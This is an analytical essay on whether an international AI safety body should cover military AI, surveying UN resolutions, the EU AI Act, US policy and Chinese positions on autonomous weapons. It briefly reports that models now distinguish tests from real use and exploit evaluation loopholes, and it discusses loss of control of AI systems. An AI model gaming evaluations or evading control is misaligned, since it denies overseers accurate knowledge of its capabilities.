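# Should an international AI safety body cover military AI?

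## What the body would do, and what counts as military AI

An international AI safety body is a proposed intergovernmental organisation that would set, monitor or enforce rules against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, and they include people losing control of AI systems they have built. Most proposals focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

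An international AI safety body would need a mandate, the part of its founding text that states what it may deal with and what powers it has. One of the hardest drafting questions is whether the mandate should cover armed forces. Most international texts on AI so far include a military exclusion, a clause that puts military or national-defence uses outside the agreement. The clause makes an agreement easier to sign, but it may also leave out some of the systems most able to cause a catastrophe. Whether a civilian-only mandate would be credible depends on what the body does, which military systems the clause excludes, and how easily work can move between the civilian and military sides.

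### Functions, and who performs them now

A common model for the body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need a similar authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

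Other proposals vary in ambition, but five functions recur. The lightest is standard-setting, in which the body would specify how developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and guard them against theft, and which test results should stop a release. Reporting would oblige developers, or the governments responsible for them, to tell the body about large training runs and test results. Inspection would let the body's staff check those reports by visiting data centres or examining the models. Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. Incident alerts would warn member states when a model had behaved dangerously or been stolen.

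These functions would intrude on a defence ministry to very different degrees. An army can adopt a testing standard without giving foreigners access to its facilities. An alert discloses an embarrassing failure, and possibly a capability that the army would rather hide. Inspection puts outsiders inside a classified facility, and licensing gives them a veto over a military programme. A government might well accept the standard but refuse inspection, so the question of whether the body should cover military AI needs a separate answer for each function.

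Evaluation techniques are unreliable even for civilian AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. International inspectors would face the same problem.

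No international body has these powers today, and the nearest arrangements are voluntary or advisory. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer describes how it plans to manage risk as its models improve. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law.

The United Nations set up two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither can compel anyone to act. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and other interested parties meet for up to two days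 a year, and the co-chairs then write a summary. The resolution does not provide for inspection, licensing or penalties.

China has sponsored a third organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026 it hosted the signing of the agreement to establish the organisation, in which representatives of 29 countries took part. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It mentions no power to inspect or license.

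### Three things called military AI

Military AI, in the broad sense, is any AI that armed forces develop, buy or use, including software that schedules lorry repairs. Governments described their interest in such uses to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a report he published in June 2025. The uses ranged from intelligence and cyber defence to logistics, peacekeeping and training simulations, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Much of this could not cause a catastrophe. Three groups of systems matter for a safety body's mandate, and people often switch between them while calling them all "military AI".

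**Autonomous weapons and targeting aids.** An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, but they still have no agreed definition. Bruun and colleagues at SIPRI describe two disputes from the 2025 meetings. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality results from how someone uses a weapon and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, to avoid including guided missiles. Most others thought that selecting a target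 already includes identifying it. The SIPRI researchers think both disputes reflect a deeper disagreement about how many weapons any future rules should cover. If a safety body's mandate used the term "autonomous weapons" to set what it covers or excludes, the same disagreement would arise over its founding text.

Targeting aids sort intelligence, propose targets or help to plan an operation, but a person formally decides whether to use force. In practice, the aids can shorten the time for deciding and narrow what that person sees, which is why many of those who made submissions to Guterres saw the greatest risks in systems that support decisions on the use of force. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) notes reports of the use of targeting aids in Gaza and Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would not cover any of these aids.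 The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which began in 2023 on the initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea, discuss military AI as a whole, but they do not bind anyone.

**AI in nuclear command.** Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communication links and procedures through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends the order. AI could classify a radar track, summarise the situation for a president with only minutes to decide, or, in the worst design, release a weapon. In his 2025 report, Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. That rule would prohibit AI from releasing a weapon but allow the other two uses, so a leader could still order a launch because of a machine's false alarm.

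Unlike battlefield weapons, these systems belong to very few governments, and the danger they pose does not depend on advanced AI. A mediocre classifier in the wrong place would be enough, so a body that monitored only the most capable models could miss the danger even if its mandate covered all military AI.

**Frontier models in defence hands.** *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do, without a fixed threshold of computing power, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on them. The same model can serve a bank and an air force. Bengio and colleagues add that developers frequently adapt general-purpose models to specialised domains. A defence agency can buy access to a frontier model from a commercial developer, adapt one whose internal parameters the developer has published, or train its own.

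Most of the difficulty in the mandate question comes from this group. The dangers that worry safety researchers, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of control, come from the model's capabilities and from how its developer trained and contained it. A model that escaped its operators' control would be no safer if a ministry owned it. Criminal and military misuse are also hard to separate in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' security analyses in which "state-associated groups", alongside other malicious actors, use AI tools in cyber operations, and some of those groups may well answer to armed forces.

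### The exclusion in existing texts

The UN General Assembly has written a military exclusion into each of its best-known resolutions on civilian AI, whoever sponsored them. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The exclusion is in the definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". Under this wording, an army's system cannot be classed as either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

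China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* concerns help for developing countries that want to build AI skills and infrastructure, and it carries the caveat that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This exclusion is the broader one because it covers developing military AI as well as using it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, still told reporters that the military dimension was also very important, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

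Later that year governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that called for the scientific panel and the dialogue. In 2025, as diplomats negotiated the terms of those two bodies, the exclusion of military AI widened over successive drafts. The second draft, from June, applied the limit only to the Compact, describing its commitments as ones "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The third applied it to the new resolution itself, in words nearly identical to the Chinese-led text of 2024. The fourth, circulated on 17 July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The UN General Assembly kept that wording in resolution 79/325, which states that the resolution and both bodies' work are "limited to the non-military domain".

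The last change matters because it limits the panel's activities, whereas a resolution that only "focuses on" civilian AI leaves its panel some room to go beyond it, for instance by assessing a military use that bears on a civilian risk. In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) described its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Mila, the Quebec research institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the panel, states that the report does not address military applications.

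The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, instead defines its scope by technology (general-purpose AI) and type of risk ("emerging risks" at the frontier of capability), and its statement of scope does not name any excluded users. The contents page lists chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, but none on military use. A reader can learn from the report what an army might do with a frontier model, though it is not organised to answer that question. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* calls military applications "an important part" of AI safety governance but explicitly limits itself to non-military settings, in keeping with its research focus.

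European lawmakers have gone further and put exclusions into binding instruments. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters of national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act of the same year exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. Both exclusions extend beyond the armed forces to intelligence and security agencies, but the Act's exemption does not cover systems that are also supplied or used for other purposes.

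It is harder to tell whether the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai covers military AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists among the organisation's objectives wider cooperation under the UN Charter, better access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Like the Foreign Ministry's announcement, it describes a development and cooperation agency. The ministry's announcement does not mention military AI. That omission does not show that the agreement excludes it, but China's own formula from 2024 makes an exclusion likely.

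States discuss military AI separately from these civilian texts. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, says the General Assembly first considered the subject in its 2024 session. Earlier talks took place in smaller groups outside the UN, and the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* was also made outside it. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The civilian texts exclude military AI, and this resolution likewise "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" within the UN between civilian and military AI.

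The military track is the weaker one. Its main result in 2025 was a decision to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. SIPRI's researchers judge that many of the conversations on AI and security are still exploratory, focused on agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. A frontier model inside a defence laboratory falls under this track, but no one on either track has the power to examine it.

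None of the three civilian resolutions defines where the military domain begins. They leave unclear whether it includes a model that a commercial laboratory trains under a defence contract and later sells to hospitals, or an ordinary chatbot that a ministry of defence uses for payroll. Resolution 78/311 points towards the purpose of the work as the test, while resolution 78/265 refers to a "domain", which could mean the user, the purpose or the budget. Diplomats can accept this vagueness in a text that obliges nobody to do much, but an inspector would need a clear definition to decide whether a data centre is covered.

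### When an exclusion makes a mandate hollow

"Hollow" is a loose charge, and three questions make it precise enough to argue about.

The harm test is whether the excluded activity could cause the catastrophe by itself. If armed forces could cause a disaster with systems that no civilian developer had worked on, even perfect supervision of every company would not make that disaster less likely.

The relocation test is whether someone can easily move a regulated activity across the line between civilian and military AI. A developer might need only a defence contract, or a ministry's name on a data centre lease. Or it might have to give up its customers, transfer its staff and chips to a government programme and accept secrecy rules that slow research. A state that relabels its leading laboratory as military may also lose the export earnings that funded it.

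The detection test is whether the move would go unnoticed. Rival governments that notice a laboratory being closed to outsiders can protest, retaliate or leave the agreement. If they don't notice, they keep following rules that their competitor has dropped.

Relocation and detection should be considered together because the civilian rules become voluntary when moving work into a military program is both easy and invisible. If the move is easy but visible, it leads to a diplomatic dispute in which the body's members at least have the facts. If the move is difficult, it will be rare whether or not anyone is watching. A failure on harm alone does less damage, because it limits what the body can prevent without weakening the rules it does apply.

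Nuclear command clearly fails the harm test, but no AI company could avoid a licence by moving its chatbot into a missile warning centre. A body that left nuclear command to other negotiations would have an incomplete mandate, but it could admit this and still do useful work on civilian models. Battlefield drones with narrow image-recognition software pose a similarly small relocation problem, and whether they fail the harm test depends on their numbers and on whether they could set off a wider war. Frontier models in defence hands are the group that could fail all three tests at once, because the capability is the same in civilian and military use, moving a model between them may take little paperwork, and secrecy is normal in military work.

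The tests also explain why existing exclusions have done so little harm. The UN panel does not license or inspect developers, so they gain nothing by escaping it, however wide its exclusion is. The UN resolutions are therefore good evidence of what governments will sign, but not of how an exclusion would work in a body with real powers. The EU's AI Act is better evidence on that question, because it puts enforceable duties on developers and so gives them a reason to seek exemption. Its military exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a company that sells one system to both an army and the public stays under the Act for the civilian part of its business. A developer who wants to escape the Act altogether has to give up the European civilian market.

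## The United States on military AI

The State Department published norms for the military use of AI a year before American diplomats led a UN resolution on AI limited to "the non-military domain". When the second Trump administration took office in 2025, the US position consisted of those norms, an internal Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, and an argument that the laws of war already apply to AI. The administration has since put speed first.

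### The Political Declaration

The State Department announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Its twelve "best practices" built on principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law.

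One of the practices was for states to keep people in control of every step essential to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Because it covered "informing" decisions, the practice would have kept people involved in producing a warning of attack as well as in ordering a launch, at least where the warning was critical to the decision.

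Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023. By then the State Department had revised the text, which now had ten measures and no longer included the nuclear sentence. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that no other state had publicly signed the first version, while more than 50 signed the second. This is weak evidence that the nuclear sentence had kept states away, because the State Department also had nearly nine months between the two versions to recruit endorsers. But CNAS urged Washington to "push for consensus" on the missing norms, which suggests that governments had not agreed on them.

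The United States dropped the sentence from the Declaration but did not abandon the principle. Fortune (2024) reported that almost the same words reappeared in the non-binding document from the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024. The United States agreed to a narrower version with China that year.

Harris counted 32 endorsing states on the first day. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that the State Department announced 47 later that month. By March 2024 there were 54, including Britain, Japan and Australia but also Libya and the Dominican Republic, though China did not join.

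The measures apply to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications. Operators should have enough training to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine without thinking. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should test it for those uses throughout its life. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

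A safety body might well ask the same of a civilian developer, but the Declaration's requirement for well-defined uses suits frontier models poorly. Steene and Jenks (2023) both advised the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the Declaration. They give the reasoning behind the requirement in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*: the vaguer the intended use, the more likely the system is to do something nobody intended. Yet an army buys a general-purpose model largely because it doesn't have to settle the uses in advance. Taken literally, the requirement would make the army define and test each use separately, which few headquarters would be willing to do.

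None of this is enforceable. Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration neither changes the endorsers' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. The endorsers say they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they have done so, but each government decides what information is appropriate, and the text assigns nobody to check.

It is unclear whether the current administration still promotes the Declaration. The State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsers in March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsers planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security does not mention the Declaration, and an administration that had lost interest could let it lapse without an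 announcement.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons are firmer because they are instructions to its staff. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department updated it on 25 January 2023.

The directive sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two, acting by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

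It can be unclear whether a human selected a weapon's target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike.

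Policy can also determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The defence company Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets and could plausibly count as autonomous, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If so, the military uses a weapon with autonomous capabilities as a semi-autonomous one, and an outside inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell which way it was being used.

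The central standard of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander who understands what a weapon will attack, and decides to release it in a given area for a given time, may have exercised enough judgment. The appropriate level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

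The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relies more on procedure than on bans. Steene and Jenks explain that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it, with some specified exceptions. The department must also test weapons realistically, and those who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version appeared that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

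Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify ambiguities from 2012, including the one about human judgment. It also warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over autonomous weapons once they left the country. The first complaint is fair, but it mostly describes a deliberate choice by Washington. Under a precise standard, commanders and critics would know in advance what would break the Pentagon's own rules.

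For a safety body, the directive's scope matters more than its vagueness. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy would therefore not cover an AI agent that broke into foreign networks on its own, although safety researchers count automated cyberattacks among the dangers of frontier models. The rule may not cover AI that plans operations or proposes targets either; according to Just Security, the definitions are unclear on this point.

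In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted at the time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether the human-judgment standard will survive unchanged.

### Why Washington says existing law is enough

American officials developed their legal argument mainly in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. Its premise is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon, including new ones. Armed forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Steene and Jenks add that the law's fundamental principles are customary law, which binds every state whatever treaties it has signed, and that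 the International Court of Justice has recognised their importance for new technologies.

In the American view, governments already have the law they need but lack a shared account of how to apply it to machines. The American delegation told the CCW talks in May 2023 that the group's job was to develop guidance, "measures that would strengthen the implementation of international humanitarian law". The United States and six allies then proposed draft articles on prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precaution and accountability, which they compiled from conclusions the group had already accepted by consensus. They said the articles would "clarify the requirements imposed by existing IHL". The other parties did not adopt them.

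Officials also argue that AI could help armies obey the law. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2023 that AI could make the use of force more precise and help commanders avoid unintended engagements. If so, a broad ban would leave civilians less protected. A non-binding approach would let armies use the technology while they work out how to use it safely, which Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins called "responsible speed".

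A clear majority of states in the CCW talks wanted a binding instrument, and campaigners saw the Political Declaration as a way to head one off. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Critics worry that a general duty to distinguish civilians from fighters leaves each army to judge whether its own machines can do so. The United States answers that armies already make such judgments about every other weapon. Which side is right depends largely on whether autonomous weapons will be predictable enough for a commander to make that judgment honestly, which the law cannot settle.

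One can accept the American argument about drones without accepting it for frontier models. Humanitarian law governs the conduct of war, so it has little bearing on a defence laboratory that, in peacetime, trains a model it cannot control or has one stolen. The Declaration's last measure is about responding to system failures, and Steene and Jenks write in explaining it that the unintended consequences "may be the result of lawful conduct". Washington therefore already tacitly accepts that obeying the law doesn't make a military system safe, but it leaves each state to decide what else to do.

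### The turn towards speed since 2025

The Biden administration opposed binding rules but lobbied other governments to adopt voluntary ones. The Trump administration is more openly hostile to international supervision. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

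The Pentagon has pressed its staff to adopt AI faster, first in its AI strategy of January 2026 and then in its doctrine. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters obtained the text, and NDTV published their findings in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

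When the reporters asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But an assurance about present practice is of little help to a body whose rules would have to last for decades.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, is the fullest statement of the new policy. It replaces President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national-security staff "without delay". They must also ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend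 on, and normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

Trump's memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence must draw up standard methods for testing national-security AI. A safety body would share these concerns, but the memorandum assigns all the work to American agencies, and much of it is likely to be classified. The civil-liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the promise to respect constitutional rights as "lip service". Whether the safety provisions are more than lip service will depend on the test methods, which outsiders may never see.

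On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. He said cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The United States has only 11 such combatant commands and last added one in 2019.

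The command does not exist yet. Hegseth assigned a team called Project Agincourt to design it, and the team's leaders set out a timetable in a memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027.

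Accounts differ on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorisation in law. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The memo seems to allow for Congress not acting, since it says the defence secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a similar command in its draft of the annual defence bill, so support for the idea extends beyond the Pentagon.

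The command would deal mostly with drones and robots, which pose a smaller relocation problem for a safety body than frontier models do. But it would still change the politics of a mandate, because its four-star commander, budget and specialist careers would give it an institutional reason to resist outside limits on autonomy. That resistance would continue under future administrations.

Some members of Congress want firmer limits on military AI. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed. Both concern American law, so even the administration's domestic critics are not proposing international supervision.

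### What this implies for a mandate

No American official appears to have said publicly whether an international AI safety body could supervise armed forces. Kratsios objected to central control of AI in general. The closest recent statement came in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Frudd (2026), who reported it, also quotes Trump as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Both men described an understanding between two governments, and neither mentioned an institution to check it. Washington's likely answer therefore has to be inferred from what it has already accepted and refused.

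Inspection faces the clearest obstacle, which predates Trump. One of the Declaration's measures requires military AI to be transparent and auditable, but only to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks add that the measure does not imply that anyone outside that state's defence establishment should be able to audit it. If an administration that was seeking other governments' support would not let its closest allies inspect its systems, a later one is unlikely to admit inspectors from a body that included China.

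Licensing would conflict directly with Trump's memorandum. A licensing body would need the power to delay a model or order its withdrawal, and the memorandum is meant to prevent both delay and outside interference in military systems. It mentions companies and adversaries but not international organisations. But a body that wanted a dangerous model withdrawn would probably have to act through the company that made it, and the company would no longer be able to comply. Under the memorandum, intelligence agencies must also watch for foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, so officials may well treat a strong safety body as a threat.

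Standards and alerts look more achievable. American officials already endorse testing, monitoring and the ability to shut systems down, and they could adopt an international standard on these points without giving outsiders access. In September 2026 Washington also agreed to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. The channel has no enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, 2026), but the agreement suggests that the administration will share some warnings with a rival when it controls what it discloses.

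Excluding armed forces from the mandate would still leave some conflict with Washington. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to bring in the newest commercial models from several suppliers and to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. If a civilian-only body could hold back a commercial model until it passed certain tests, the Pentagon would have to wait too. Washington would probably demand that developers be free to supply the armed forces first. The military exclusion would then become a way around the licence, because a developer refused permission to sell a model to the public could keep improving it under a defence contract.

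## China on military AI

China officially supports more international regulation of military AI than the United States does. Its diplomats have supported a treaty against some autonomous weapons, and its government wants a universal framework for military AI. But the treaty would ban almost nothing that an army would want to build, and China would leave each state to write and apply most of the other rules. China has also been selective about where it discusses military AI, which affects whether a safety body's mandate could include it.

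### The five features

China set out its position on autonomous weapons in a series of papers for the CCW talks. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on their use, on the model of the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. The China analyst Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that the next paper, in April 2018, left out this support and described the weapons very narrowly. In that description, a lethal autonomous weapon has five features:

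1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

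Four years later China used almost the same list, this time to define the weapons it wanted banned. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It proposed a treaty against weapons with all five features. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from a peace group that follows the talks, also understood the proposal to cover only weapons with all five. China added that the list was not complete, but adding features would not widen the ban if a weapon had to have every one of them.

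A loitering drone carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose its software recognises air-defence radars and dives on them without an operator's approval, but an operator can recall it at any moment before the dive. The drone is clearly lethal, but it may not be autonomous in China's sense, because a person chose the area and could have intervened until the dive. The operator can stop it, so it lacks the third feature, and that alone puts it outside the ban. It also attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target, and its software does not change in flight. It therefore has at most two of the five features.

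If jamming cut the radio link and nobody could recall the drone, it would have three of the features the ban requires, but the ban still would not cover it. The drone would also have to attack whatever it met and teach itself functions its makers did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban would therefore add little to existing law, which Washington considers sufficient.

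The jammed drone does not fit the acceptable category either, because acceptable weapons are always under human control and people can suspend them at any time. China did not say what should happen to weapons that fall between the two categories, though they may turn out to be the most common kind. Armies want autonomy partly so that a weapon keeps working when its communication link fails, and China lists less dependence on humans and better survivability among the purposes of autonomy.

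Taken literally, China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than the Pentagon's standard, which lets a commander release a weapon and let it run. But China would let countries choose measures "based on their own national situation", so a lax army and a careful one could both claim to comply.

The paper covers only platforms with a lethal payload. China argued that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement, and that a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern however autonomous it is. An AI agent that broke into foreign networks would be outside these talks, just as it is outside the Pentagon's directive. Targeting aids are harder to classify, because they contribute to what China calls the "killing chain" but carry no payload.

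### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018, the last day of that month's talks, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked what this meant, the delegation said China supported a ban on use but not on development or production, according to *Report on Activities* by the campaign's coordinator (Wareham, 2018). The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of 26 states calling for a ban. Britain, France, Russia and the United States rejected any new law at the same meeting, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list.

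On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it building such weapons. She suggested that Beijing might want to put pressure on democracies, whose armed forces have to worry more about public opinion, while remaining free to build the weapons itself. This would fit the Chinese military's concept of "legal warfare", which includes using law to restrict an adversary.

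China's position can also be read more charitably. The blinding-laser protocol that China took as its model prohibits using or transferring the weapons but does not mention developing or producing them, so China was asking for a kind of treaty that the CCW already had. A government can also sincerely want nobody to use a weapon and still fear being the only one without it. Whatever the motive, a ban on use alone is weak, because an army that stores the weapons can break the rule on the first day of a war, and inspectors would have nothing to check before then.

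It is unclear whether China still proposes to prohibit only the use of the weapons. In 2022 it wrote of prohibiting the weapons, without repeating that limit, but it again gave the laser protocol as the example to follow. It also asked states to show "self-restraint" in research and development, without saying what they should refrain from.

A rule on use would come too late for frontier models, because a laboratory can lose control of a model or have it stolen before any commander uses it.

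### Military AI beyond weapons

China's statements on military AI as a whole are broader, though much less precise. China submitted the main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), to the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The paper urges countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It calls for weapons to stay under human control and for armies to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also urges countries to restrict the military use of AI data, train operators, avoid fielding technologies prematurely and limit their proliferation.

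Many of these requests resemble the measures in the Political Declaration, and the 2021 paper differs mainly in its politics. It opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and defends every country's right to technological progress, which reads as a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports. It calls for a "universal international regime" but does not describe an institution to run it.

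Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a general statement on AI, but it also asks all countries to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using military AI. Resolution 78/311, which China sponsored the following year, left military AI out. Defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian has also cited the initiative while discussing military AI, in remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*.

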